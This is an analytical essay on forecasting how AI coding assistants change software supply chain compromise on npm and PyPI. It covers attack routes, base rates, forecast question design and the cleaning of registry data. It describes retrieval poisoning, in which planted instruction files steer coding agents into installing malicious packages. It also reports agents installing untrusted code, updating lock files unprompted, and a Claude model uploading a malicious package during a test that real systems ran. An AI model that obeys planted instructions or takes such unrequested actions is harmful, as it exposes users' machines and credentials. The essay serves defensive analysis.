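# Forecasting how AI coding assistants will change software supply chain compromise, using package registry data

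## How malicious packages reach developers, and where AI assistants come in

A software supply chain attack reaches its victims through the components they use to build their programs. Most programmers use packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that their tools download from a public store called a registry. Examples are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can open an account and publish, and some people publish malicious packages. A malicious package is a package, or a single version of one, that somebody wrote or altered to harm whoever installs it. A compromise happens when its code runs on any machine or build system other than one set up to study it.

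AI coding assistants now recommend packages, and many can also install them. A forecaster can estimate how this changes the rate of compromise because registries and security firms record how many malicious packages were found, how long they stayed online, and how often they were downloaded. Using those records requires knowing how an install command ends up running a stranger's code.

### One install command, step by step

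The command `npm install axios` installs axios, a popular library for sending requests over the web. Because the command doesn't specify a version, the installer normally picks the one tagged "latest" in the registry, as npm's documentation describes, and downloads it with everything it depends on. Axios becomes a direct dependency of the developer's project. The packages that axios needs, and the packages that those need in turn, are indirect dependencies, and most developers never look at them. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an earlier finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

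In the early hours of 31 March 2026 (UTC), this three-word command installed a trojan. An attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and, at 00:21, published axios 1.14.1 under the "latest" tag. According to Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), the source code was identical to the previous release. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, whose name resembles the genuine crypto-js. No axios code used it, but npm downloaded it and ran its postinstall script, a command that a package's author can set to run during installation. The script checked the operating system and downloaded a program that gives an outsider remote control of the machine. It then deleted itself and replaced the package's description file with a clean copy.

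Because of bugs, the attack's remote-control program never opened its session on Windows and crashed in Linux containers. Those machines still count as compromised under the definition above, since the attacker's code ran on them, so a forecast of compromises does not predict how much damage attacks will do.

Whether a project installed axios 1.14.1 that night depended on how it specified its package versions. Projects usually list a range, such as "1.14.0 or any later release below 2.0". Pinning replaces the range with one exact version, but only for the package it names, and the packages underneath can still change version. A lock file covers the whole dependency tree. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, the file records the exact version, download address and cryptographic hash of every package, direct or indirect, so that later installs reproduce the same tree. With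 a lock file from the day before, a plain `npm install` would have kept axios 1.14.0. That protection lapses when somebody starts a new project, adds a package or upgrades one, all common tasks for an AI assistant. Not everyone uses lock files, either. PyPI's *Incident Report* on the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a popular Python package, estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version.

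npm has since restricted install scripts. Until the summer of 2026, it ran the scripts of every dependency automatically. Version 12, which GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July, runs none of them unless the project allows it. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes how the developer reviews the pending scripts, approves the trusted ones and saves the list with the project. On a machine with version 12, the axios payload would have been on the disk but would not have run.

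Malicious code can also run after installation. Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020), in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, studied 174 malicious packages and distinguished code that runs during installation from code that runs during testing or when the finished program is in use. Recent attackers have used the later triggers. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reports that the malware in a May 2026 PyPI release of the mistralai package started when a program imported the package. In September, Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, described infected releases of two packages from the developer MemTensor, one on npm and one on PyPI. Their malware ran only when the packages were used, so switching off install scripts did not stop it. npm data from before July 2026 therefore come from a time when an install and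 an execution were nearly the same event. The difference between the two has since grown, by an amount that depends on how many users upgrade and how quickly attackers move to later triggers.

### Routes of attack

Ohm and colleagues say attackers either publish a new package and get people to install it, or infect a package that already has users. Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, according to PyPI. Infected packages are rarer, but many of their users' tools fetch updates automatically.

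**Typosquatting** means registering a misspelling of a popular package's name so that people install it by mistake. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) gives the example of *loadsh*, a package published to catch developers who wanted *lodash*.

**Dependency confusion** targets companies that keep private packages in an internal registry. The attacker publishes a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry, and an installer that searches both registries takes the public one. *DONAPI* (2024), a paper on detecting malicious npm packages, recounts a test attack by the researcher Birsan, who found that PayPal's developers used a package called *auth-PayPal*. The package did not exist on npm, so anyone could have claimed the name. *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025) lists a real attempt, *@swiggy-private/analytics*, which targeted the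 internal systems of the food delivery company Swiggy.

**Hijacked packages** are legitimate ones whose account or release process an attacker has taken over, as with axios. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces the maintainer's account of the attack. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. There the maintainer was prompted to update something on the computer that was supposedly out of date. The "update" was malware that gave the attackers the npm credentials. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15 by the maintainer's timeline, but at about 03:40 according to Datadog. The time they were online is therefore uncertain by more than a tenth, even though this is one of the best-documented attacks of the year.

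**Self-spreading worms** automate hijacking. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that on 4 August 2026 attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data storage library. Their malware searched each infected machine for publishing credentials. According to Microsoft, it then downloaded the latest version of every package the victim could publish, inserted itself, raised the version number by one small step and republished the package. It also wrote itself into the settings of Anthropic's AI assistant Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code, so ordinary work on an infected project could restart it.

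The size of that worm depends on what is counted. It was one campaign, meaning one operation by one set of attackers, but it hit more than 400 packages and, by the count in CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), more than 1,300 package versions. The two billion monthly downloads in the headlines measure how popular those packages normally are. The number of people who installed an infected version must be far smaller.

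### What an AI assistant changes

Some assistants only suggest code. The developer reads the suggestion, copies it and types the install command, and may notice an odd name. A coding agent runs commands itself, including install commands. Bagmar and Saraf argue that the brief look before pressing Enter has kept the danger tolerable, though it was never designed as a safeguard, and that agents remove it. How much of it they remove depends on the product and its settings. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Claude Code displayed each command for approval, while GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI ran commands immediately when started with the appropriate option. Agents can also be more careful than people. Those tested corrected obvious misspellings such as *tranformers* almost every time, though they rarely objected to an untrusted source.

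An assistant can steer a developer towards a malicious package in several ways.

Package hallucination happens when a language model names a package that does not exist. By itself, it does no harm beyond a failed install. How often it happens varies widely between models.

Slopsquatting is registering a malicious package under a name that language models hallucinate. It resembles typosquatting, but the attacker relies on a model's errors instead of a person's typos.

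In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants text where an AI assistant will look things up, so that the assistant recommends or installs the attacker's package. The text may be in a project's setup instructions, on a web page or in a file of add-on instructions for the assistant.

*Trust Me, Import This* (2026), which studies poisoned add-on instructions, stresses that a slopsquatter has to wait for a model to invent a package name, whereas a poisoner causes the model to choose the malicious package. A forecaster can estimate a model's hallucination rate by asking it many coding questions. The risk from poisoning depends most on how often agents read planted text in ordinary work, which tests on prepared projects can't measure.

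A compromise is AI-mediated if an assistant chose, recommended or installed the malicious package, and the compromise would probably not have happened without the assistant. Suppose a developer asked an agent to add axios at one in the morning on 31 March, and the agent installed the malware. This compromise does not qualify, because the developer would have run the same command without the agent. It would qualify if the agent had added axios on its own initiative to a project that did not need it. Counting every compromise in which an agent installed the package would make AI look responsible for more and more compromises simply because more people use agents.

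### Base rates and the chain from upload to compromise

A base rate is the frequency of an event in past data, used as the starting point for a forecast. Infosecurity Magazine, which published Muncaster's report, had earlier covered npm worms of the Shai-Hulud type in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. The August 2026 worm brings the total to four in twelve months, or one a quarter. If worms arrived independently at that steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next three months would be 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The magazine also covered a worm called IndonesianFoods, which published 44,000 packages in November 2025. Including it raises the rate to five a year and the chance to 71%. These figures are a better starting point than an impression, but both are probably a little high because the twelve months begin with the first worm on the list. One magazine's coverage is also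 not a complete count of worms.

The forecast starts from the base rate because most evidence about AI doesn't provide one. An experiment may show that agents install a planted package in nine runs out of ten, but not how many agents will ever encounter one. With a base rate, each claim about AI can be stated as an estimate of how much AI raises or lowers that rate.

For compromises, the number comes from a chain of steps. *DONAPI* describes an attack as publishing a malicious package, getting users to install it and running the code. Adding the time for which the package stays available gives a sum that past records can fill in:

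compromises = the sum, over all malicious packages, of (hours available × installs per hour × share of installs in which the code runs on a real target)

The last factor is needed because security scanners and mirror sites also download packages, and because some downloaded code never runs. The sum has to be calculated package by package, or at least separately for new and hijacked packages. Suppose one typosquat stays online for 240 hours and gets one install every five hours, while one hijacked package stays online for 3 hours and gets 1,000 installs an hour. Together they get 48 + 3,000 = 3,048 installs. Multiplying the averages instead (two packages, 121.5 hours, about 500 installs an hour) gives roughly 121,500, about forty times too many. Averaging overestimates the total because heavily used packages tend to be reported quickly, so they seldom stay online for long.

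AI can act on every factor, and not always in the attacker's favour.

| Link in the chain | What past records measure | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uploads | Advisories (published records of malicious packages) and campaigns per month | Attackers write packages faster and gain hallucinated names to register |
| Time available | Takedown latency: hours from upload to quarantine or removal | Defenders screen uploads with AI; attackers use AI to disguise code |
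| Installs per package | Downloads while the package was online | Assistants recommend hallucinated or planted names; agents skip the human pause but catch some misspellings |
| Code runs on a real target | Share of downloads by real users whose settings let the code start | Agents import or run a package straight after installing it |

The bottom row, malware that waits for an import, is easy to overlook. Bagmar and Saraf's standard request told each agent to install a project's dependencies and then check the setup by importing its main module. This ordinary request can set off such malware even where the installer blocks every script.

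Adjustments of this kind risk double counting. Coding agents were already in wide use in 2026, so download and removal records from that year include whatever effect they had by then. A forecaster who takes 2026 as the base and multiplies by the full effect of AI counts part of it twice. The adjustment should cover only changes after the base year, namely more use of agents, different models and different default settings. Records from before coding agents would avoid the overlap, but they also predate the worms and npm's new rules on install scripts.

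## Writing a question that can be settled

Nobody can score a forecast on the question "Will AI increase supply chain compromise?" *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the public forecasting site Metaculus, recommends asking whether a clairvoyant could say definitively that the event did or did not happen, a test the site credits to the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock. A clairvoyant would first have to ask what counts as a compromise, which period the question covers, and what the increase is measured against. Even complete knowledge of 2027 would not settle the question, because "increase" compares that year with a 2027 without AI assistants, which nobody will observe.

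A question that can be settled is about something observable and specifies a unit, a period, a source and a rule for doubtful cases. It leaves out the effect of AI, which the forecaster considers when reasoning about the answer.

The choice of source can make a clear question misleading. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, separates ambiguous questions, whose outcome people can dispute, from misaligned ones, whose outcome is clear but isn't what the asker wanted to know. A betting site once asked whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to confirm it, so the site settled the question as "no". A question about AI-mediated compromises that required an official finding could easily be settled as "no" even if such compromises had occurred.

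### Six ways to count one attack

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that programs use to call language models. The size of that attack depends on the unit used to count it, such as packages or versions.

| Unit | Who publishes it | Count for the March LiteLLM attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads (malicious versions) | Registries and the security firms that watch them | 2 |
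| Advisories | Security firms and open databases | 1 in the database discussed below |
| Campaigns | Security firms, by their own judgement | 1, or part of a larger one |
| Installs | Registries, as download statistics | About 47,000 downloads |
| Machines compromised | Individual victims, if they choose to | Unknown |
| Organisations compromised | Firms that obtain the stolen data | More than 2,500, most of them from an earlier attack |

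Uploads are easy to count, but one worm can inflate the total by republishing more than a thousand versions. Counting advisories removes some of that inflation, because one advisory can cover several versions. OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, covers both LiteLLM versions. *Attacking the Assembly Line*, by the security firm Sonatype, uses a broader grouping, defining an advisory as an alert about one malicious package or a cluster of probably related ones. It reports 3,430 advisories for 2025, against an average of 931 a year from 2021 to 2023, though Sonatype acknowledges that better detection and changes in classification may have affected the totals. Advisory counts also give a package that nobody installed the same weight as one that reached thousands of machines.

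Campaigns suit questions about how often attackers strike, but their boundaries are a matter of judgement. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, the attackers reached LiteLLM with credentials from an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. Analysts may count that as one campaign or two. The name "the LiteLLM compromise" is also ambiguous now, because LiteLLM's release pipeline published another compromised version on 21 October, as Jensen and Wang report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

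Installs are a closer measure of harm, but scanners and mirror sites inflate download counts, such as the 47,000 in 46 minutes that the AI company FutureSearch reports in *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*. Counts of affected organisations are hard to tie to a single attack. The security firm CloudSEK estimated more than 2,500, but SOCRadar, another security firm, found that 95% of the affected organisations were in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Only about 125 first appeared afterwards. Some of the others may also have installed LiteLLM that day, so the number of LiteLLM victims can't be determined from these data.

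The forecast is about compromised machines, the one unit for which nobody publishes counts. For this kind of problem, Gil suggests asking several precise questions about proxies. Advisories are a reasonable proxy for the supply of malicious packages because one firm counts them by a stated definition. For takedown latency and AI-mediated cases, campaigns are a better unit because counting by campaign prevents a single worm from dominating the result.

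### Testing whether a compromise is AI-mediated

Both parts of the definition of an AI-mediated compromise need to be more precise before anyone can apply them. When counting cases, the assistant's role should mean that a model's output called for the package or for the update that brought it in. To judge whether the compromise would probably have happened anyway, an assessor should imagine the same person doing the same task without an assistant while the malicious version was online. The case meets this second part of the definition if the chance of a compromise is then below one half.

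*Supply chain attacks every other morning*, by the security firm GitGuardian, describes a case that passes. GitGuardian helped investigate a machine-learning experiment that depended on LiteLLM and had a lock file. A coding agent decided to update the lock file, and the update downloaded and ran the malicious release. The project was outside the company's monitoring, and people noticed only because the machine was under unusual load.

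A rough calculation shows why the second part of the test is met. LiteLLM's *Security Update* warns people who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a window of 5.35 hours. If the developer would otherwise have refreshed the lock file once a month, at a random time, the chance of doing so inside that window is 5.35 ÷ 730, or 0.7%. The answer would change if the developer had told the agent to update everything that afternoon, because without the agent the developer would probably have run the update by hand.

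An ordinary automated build that installed the same release does not pass. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the company, which makes tools for AI developers, searched the build logs of more than 50 code repositories and found two automated workflows that had installed a malicious version. These builds ran `pip install` without a lock file and took the newest version, so no model was involved in the choice. An agent's code change might have started one of the builds, but Comet's engineers were looking for version numbers. Even then, the case would pass only if nothing else had started a build in those hours.

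Automation alone does not show that AI was involved. After the axios attack, GitGuardian found 214 pull requests (proposed code changes) that moved public projects to the malicious version. Bots, mostly Dependabot and Renovate, opened 154 of them. These two bots follow fixed rules to keep dependencies up to date. The first such update came five minutes after the upload.

FutureSearch's own infection is harder to classify. An engineer there had the AI code editor Cursor open. Cursor automatically started an MCP server, a small local program that gives an assistant extra tools, and the launcher uvx fetched the newest LiteLLM for it. The server would not have been running without an AI editor, so the case meets the second part of the test. But it fails the tightened first part, because no model output triggered the download and any editor with plug-ins could have caused one in the same way.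 A forecaster who wants to track the risk from AI tooling as a whole should count such cases separately.

Malware written with AI but installed by a person also doesn't count as AI-mediated, because AI had no part in the installation. The same reasoning applies when an AI model uploads a malicious package itself. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) recounts how a Claude model did this during a security test and 15 real systems ran the package. At most 14 of those were compromises, since one was a malware scanner, and none counts as AI-mediated unless an assistant on the receiving end picked the package. The AI Incident Database lists the 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool, in which the malware used AI programs on the victim's machine to search for files. That attack doesn't count either, because the malware used AI only after it was installed.

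Even a complete count of passing cases would not equal the number of compromises that AI adds. Suppose agents took over all lock-file updates and made them as often as people did, but at different hours. Nearly every compromise would pass the test, because the person would have updated at some other time, yet the total number of compromises would stay the same. The count also omits every installation that a careful agent refused. It measures how often assistants are involved, while estimating their net effect requires comparing rates.

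### Cases in which an assistant added the package

The best-documented example of an assistant adding a malicious dependency comes from the security firm ReversingLabs. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a campaign of 60 packages that the firm attributes to a North Korean group. The attackers published bait packages that offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware themselves, but listed malicious packages as dependencies. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers switched the bait package to a replacement, so the bait package kept its reputation.

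On 28 February 2026, a change to openpaw-graveyard, an automated crypto trading program, added one of the bait packages, @solana-launchpad/sdk. The record of the change lists Claude Opus as co-author. Pezo writes that the program then ran the malicious code and leaked credentials, but presents no log from a victim's machine. The co-author line shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude or the developer picked the package. Pezo argues that the boastful documentation was aimed at coding agents, though it could also have persuaded a developer searching npm for the same function.

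Pezo's other example fits the first part of the test better. In January, a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages, that it had created a cryptocurrency and that the same bait package had a function it needed. The evidence for that is mostly what the bot itself wrote.

PromptMink is therefore a confirmed case of an assistant helping to add a malicious dependency and a probable case of AI-mediated compromise. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), classes it as realised harm. But AI generated the entry's explanation from press coverage, so it adds no evidence.

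Other reports come close to describing a compromise. In October, a planted file contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install the npm package function-color, but a security product blocked the installation, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Nothing was installed, so this was not a compromise. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, relays an experiment in which researchers registered package names that appeared in companies' documentation but that nobody owned. Agents inside several large companies installed the packages, but these were not compromises either because the packages were harmless.

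### Why reports rarely identify the installer

People cleaning up after an attack need to know which machines ran the malicious version and which credentials to replace. Few record whether a person or an agent typed the install command, because it doesn't affect that work. LiteLLM asked users when they had installed the package, whether they had pinned the version, and whether another package had pulled it in.

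Package registries can't reliably show whether a coding agent downloaded a package. *pre-PEP*, a draft proposal on Python's discussion forum, explains that PyPI's download statistics come from the user-agent string, a short text that identifies the installer, and depend largely on what pip puts there. If an agent runs pip, the string identifies pip. Hugging Face, a public store of AI models, has a Python library that detects coding agents and adds their names to requests, but 38% of the requests marked as coming from agents in June 2026 carried no registered name. Code repositories also have incomplete records of agent use. Amplifying, which tracks agents on GitHub, found an agent's mark on 20.9% of recent pull requests in public Python projects, but some agents work under the developer's own identity and leave no public trace.

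Investigators can find out which program started an installation if they look early. FutureSearch's engineer traced the infection to Cursor and uvx on the day of the attack. The researchers in Schneier's account built their packages to report which programs had started each installation, and so identified Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes.

Any count of confirmed cases is therefore probably far too low. Both LiteLLM infections with a known trigger were discovered because the machine slowed down, which in FutureSearch's case was due to a bug in the malware. Quieter malware on an unmonitored experiment might never be noticed. Security vendors and journalists have reason to favour an AI angle, which puts some upward pressure on the count. Assistants that sign their work will also be overrepresented.

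The trend is even less reliable. Suppose assistants mediate compromises in 50 campaigns every year, and investigators identify the installer in 4% of them one year and 8% the next. The recorded count doubles from two to four, although only the record-keeping has changed.

### Three questions for 2027

Forecasts on all three questions close on 31 December 2026, and all times are in UTC. Metaculus normally rejects questions that take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. The first question meets that limit, but the other two need a named judge with no stake in the result who can spend several days reading incident reports.

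**How many malicious package advisories will Sonatype report for 2027?**

- The answer is the first full-year total for 2027 that Sonatype publishes between 1 January and 30 September 2028, covering all registries, before it excludes any mass-publication campaigns.
- If Sonatype revises its 2025 total of 3,430 by then, the judge multiplies the 2027 figure by 3,430 and divides by the revised figure. A total of 6,000, with 2025 revised to 4,000, would settle at 5,145. This removes much of the effect of a change in method.
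- If no total appears, the judge asks Sonatype for one in writing. Without an answer by 31 December 2028, the question is void. Another firm's total is no substitute, because it may group packages differently.

**Will the median takedown latency for hijacked packages on npm and PyPI be under three hours in 2027?**

- The sample is every campaign that uploaded its first malicious version of a hijacked package in 2027 and has an OSV entry by 31 March 2028. Each campaign counts once, through that first version. If analysts disagree about whether two attacks belong together, the judge separates them when their first uploads are more than seven days apart.
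- Latency runs from the upload to quarantine or removal. The judge takes each time from the registry if it gives one, then from the package's maintainers, then from the earliest report by a security firm. This order matters: the maintainer's and Datadog's removal times for axios put its latency on either side of three hours.
- The publication time of an advisory never stands in for a removal time. OSV's LiteLLM entry appeared nearly 28 hours after the start of the exposure window.
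- A version still online on 31 March 2028 ranks as slower than all the others. The judge leaves out campaigns with a missing time and publishes how many there were. With fewer than ten usable campaigns, the question is void.

**In how many campaigns will at least one AI-mediated compromise in 2027 be confirmed?**

- A campaign counts if a public report, dated no later than 31 March 2028, describes a qualifying compromise on npm or PyPI during 2027. The report must come from the victim or from someone who examined the victim's records.
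- The report must establish that the malicious code ran on a machine not set up to study it, and that a model's output called for the package or the update. It must also give a reason to think the compromise would probably not have happened otherwise, for example that nobody had asked for the update or that the model had invented the package name.
- Blocked installations, researchers' harmless packages and rule-based update bots don't count. Incident databases may lead the judge to a case but can't confirm one.
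- If no case qualifies, the answer is zero. The judge also records in how many campaigns any report identified who or what started an installation, so that better record-keeping does not pass for a rise in AI-mediated cases.

Of the 2026 cases above, only the March LiteLLM campaign counts under these rules, based on GitGuardian's investigation. PromptMink would also count if someone published logs showing that the malware ran and that Claude had picked the package.

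## Choosing and cleaning the count of malicious packages

A forecast of Sonatype's advisories for 2027 starts from how fast the number of malicious packages has grown. Security firms report different counts even for the same year. Sonatype alone published two totals for 2025, one more than 130 times the other.

Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) lists 454,648 new malicious packages across npm, PyPI and three other public stores, but the firm issued only 3,430 advisories for the year. JFrog, another security firm, found 177,000 packages, according to CIO Influence's *The Hidden Costs of AI at Scale* (2026). ReversingLabs' *RL SSCS Report 2026* (2026) reports 10,819 on npm, nearly 90% of the firm's detections, which puts its total at about 12,000. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* tracks attacks by campaign and covers 14 from that year.

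| Who counted | Unit | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | Packages, including spam | 454,648 |
| JFrog | Packages | 177,000 |
| ReversingLabs | Packages | About 12,000 |
| Sonatype | Advisories, each for one package or a cluster | 3,430 |
| Phoenix Security | Campaigns | 14 |

Spam accounts for much of the gap. Sonatype labels 55.9% of its 454,648 packages "repository abuse", which includes packages that collect reward tokens or advertise spam links. Another 27.5% are "potentially unwanted applications", such as empty packages and demos with passwords left in the code. Sonatype says these don't necessarily harm the developer who installs them. Removing both groups leaves about 75,000 packages, which is an estimate because Sonatype can give one package several labels. Clustering explains much of the remaining difference between 75,000 packages and 3,430 advisories. ReversingLabs'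 total is only a sixth of 75,000, probably because the firm uses stricter criteria and different detection tools.

A forecaster can make a raw count usable in six steps: choose a unit of counting, remove spam, group packages by campaign, date each package by when it was uploaded, allow for changes in detection, and divide by the number of new projects. Spam should be removed early because a single flood of it left in the data distorts every later step.

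### Fix the unit and remove the spam

The unit of counting can change within a single database. In June and July 2026, the package scanner Amazon Inspector filed 25 reports on openai-agents-helpers, an npm package that impersonated an OpenAI tool. Each report covered one version, and OSV merged them into one record. Counting reports would record that package as 25 attacks. One record per package name is a sensible unit for most purposes.

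The largest wave of spam packages in 2025 shows how spam can inflate the count. A blockchain project called tea.xyz pays open source developers in cryptocurrency according to how much their packages appear to be used. Spammers automatically published packages that depended on one another in circles to inflate their apparent use, and each package included a file linking it to a cryptocurrency wallet. Amazon's researchers found more than 150,000 of these packages on npm in October and November (AWS, *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*). The packages contained no overtly malicious code.

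Those 150,000 packages make up a third of Sonatype's total for the year. Adding them to ReversingLabs' count of 12,000 would have made it more than thirteen times as large, although they posed no additional danger to anyone's machine.

Amazon submitted every package to OpenSSF, an industry foundation whose public repository of malicious package reports feeds the OSV database. Each package received its own identifier, on average within half an hour. According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research*, Amazon had identified a total of 188,538 malicious npm packages by May 2026, so about four fifths came from this one flood.

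This is almost certainly the flood that Sonatype calls IndonesianFoods, the worm that Infosecurity Magazine put at 44,000 packages. Its packages did not harm the people who installed them, so a forecaster of compromises should also leave it out of the worm count and use a rate of four worms a year instead of five.

A workable rule is to count only packages that could steal data, damage files, run an outsider's commands or fetch further malicious code. The rule also has to exclude researchers' harmless test packages, because OpenSSF accepts reports of "security researcher activity".

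Floods also come at irregular intervals. Sonatype (2026) counted 21,764 new malicious packages in the first quarter of 2026, for a running total of 1,346,867. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) put the total above 1.8 million by the end of June. The second quarter therefore added more than 450,000 packages, about as many as all of 2025 and about twenty times as many as the first quarter. Sonatype attributes the volume to repository abuse and to trojans published in bulk, nearly all of it on npm.

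### Group by campaign

Malicious packages left after spam filtering still come in families. Sonatype linked more than 800 packages from 2025 to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group, and traced 341 of them to 32 originals, which the attackers had copied about ten times each under new names. A forecaster can group packages as Sonatype does, by shared code, naming patterns, publishing habits, dependencies on one another, and the servers they contact.

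A single campaign can greatly inflate the count of malicious packages. Phoenix Security recorded 111 malicious package versions in 2025 and 497 between January and 7 June 2026, about 4.5 times as many. One worm in May produced 226 of the 497. Without it, the 2026 count is 2.4 times the 2025 count, close to the 2.6-fold rise in campaigns, from 14 to 37.

Even the campaign figures may overstate growth. They rose from 14 in a year to 37 in just over five months, a sixfold increase in the rate. But Phoenix warns that its view of the period before 2025 was limited, and its coverage probably kept widening afterwards.

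After grouping, the cleaned data should have one row per campaign with its packages listed underneath, because the sum in the first section uses the number of packages, their hours online and their installs.

### Date by upload

In March 2025, a North Korean group added a malicious file to the npm package typo-crypto. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* explains that Amazon's researchers found the file much later, while investigating a web domain connected with the group behind the axios attack. The public record, OSV's *MAL-2026-3400* (2026), dates from 8 May 2026. A count by record number or publication date will therefore place this attack in 2026, about 14 months late.

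Importing older reports causes the same error on a larger scale. OpenSSF's repository opened in October 2023 with more than 15,000 reports from earlier collections (Brown and Harush Kadouri, 2023). Counting by publication date would make these reports look like a huge wave of attacks at the launch.

The upload time has to come from the registry, or from a firm that kept a copy of the package, because the date on an OSV record shows when somebody published the report. Even with correct upload dates, the count for the latest year always looks too low, because researchers have had less time to discover recent uploads. One remedy is to count only packages that somebody reported within a fixed period after upload, such as 90 days. This would exclude typo-crypto and similar late discoveries from all other years.

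### Allow for changed detection effort

A proper monthly series requires downloading the OpenSSF repository, leaving out withdrawn reports and replacing each record's date with the upload date. The record numbers are a quick substitute because they restart each January and rise as new reports arrive. The series below runs from OSV's *MAL-2026-331* (2026), published on 19 January, to number 18,757, the newest entry in OSV's *Vulnerability Database* on 8 November.

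| Period in 2026 | New record numbers | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January to 11 May | 3,177 | 28 |
| 11 May to 29 June | 3,074 | 63 |
| 29 June to 14 July | 4,004 | 267 |
| 14 July to 5 August | 2,768 | 126 |
| 5 August to 9 September | 2,731 | 78 |
| 9 September to 8 November | 2,672 | 45 |

The count rose almost tenfold between spring and early July and then fell. Changes in detection are a more likely explanation for much of this peak than changes in attackers' activity. On 9 July, Amazon filed reports on 23 older versions of openai-agents-helpers within 48 minutes, which suggests that it was working through old uploads. Amazon's report numbers advanced by 1,554 in the ten days to 9 July, whereas it identified only 619 packages in all of April. Several reports can concern one package, so these two figures are not directly comparable, but they also suggest that Amazon's reporting increased.

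Batches also distort the series. On 5 August, the identifier numbers rose by 1,265 in a little over nine hours, from OSV's *MAL-2026-12089* (2026) to OSV's *MAL-2026-13354* (2026). The keyv worm had struck the day before, but it hit only a little over 400 packages, so it can't explain the whole increase.

A few contributors supply most of the data. According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, more than half of the new npm reports each month come from GitHub's own advisories. By 13 May 2026, Amazon had identified 12 malicious packages on PyPI, all from that same week, so it had evidently just started reporting there. Any rise in public PyPI records after May therefore partly reflects Amazon's new reporting.

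Two detectors that work independently can help separate attackers' activity from defenders' effort. Suppose 1,000 malicious packages appear every year. In the first year, detector A finds 600 and detector B finds 400, with 240 found by both, so their combined public list has 760. In the second year, A improves and finds 900, the overlap grows to 360, and the combined list grows to 940. The public count has risen by 24%, although the true number hasn't changed. Multiplying the two detectors' counts and dividing by the overlap gives the true number in both years: 600 × 400 ÷ 240 = 1,000 and 900 × 400 ÷ 360 = 1,000.

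OpenSSF's records keep the source of each report, so a forecaster can calculate how many packages two detectors both found. Estimating the total from that overlap assumes that the detectors work independently. Security firms share tips and read each other's reports, which enlarges the overlap and makes the estimate too low. They also tend to miss the same well-hidden malware. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing years than for measuring the true total.

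### Divide by new projects

If the number of packages of every kind doubles, twice as many malicious ones may mean only that publishing has become easier. PyPI gained more than 130,000 new projects in 2025 (PyPI, 2025). ReversingLabs counted 891 malicious packages on PyPI that year, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). That is about 7 for every 1,000 new projects.

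If new projects doubled to 712 a day and malicious packages doubled with them, the share would stay at 7 per 1,000, but users would face twice as many malicious packages. This could happen if AI assistants help both honest and malicious developers publish more. A forecast of compromises should therefore use the number of malicious packages, and use the share only to work out why that number changed.

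The denominator needs cleaning as well. Sonatype counts 214,800 components added to PyPI in 2025, 65% more than PyPI's own figure. Using Sonatype's count would lower the share to about 4 per 1,000. Either source may be adequate for measuring a trend if the forecaster uses it for every year.

Sonatype counts 749,700 new components on npm in 2025. ReversingLabs' count of 10,819 malicious packages is 1.4% of that total, or 1.8% if the total includes the token-farming packages and they are removed. This is more believable than the 60% implied by Sonatype's own count of 454,648 malicious packages, more than 99% of which are on npm. Much of Sonatype's malicious count is spam, and its component total may also leave out packages that npm had already removed.

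The number of releases is a better denominator for hijacked packages than the number of new projects. Hijacked packages by definition existed before the attack, and each release from an existing project is an opportunity to insert malicious code. Sonatype counts 11.18 million releases on npm in 2025.

### npm's rise and PyPI's fall

ReversingLabs (2026) reported that its detections of malicious packages rose by 73% in 2025. They more than doubled on npm but fell by 43% on PyPI, from 1,575 to 891, and by 60% on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform.

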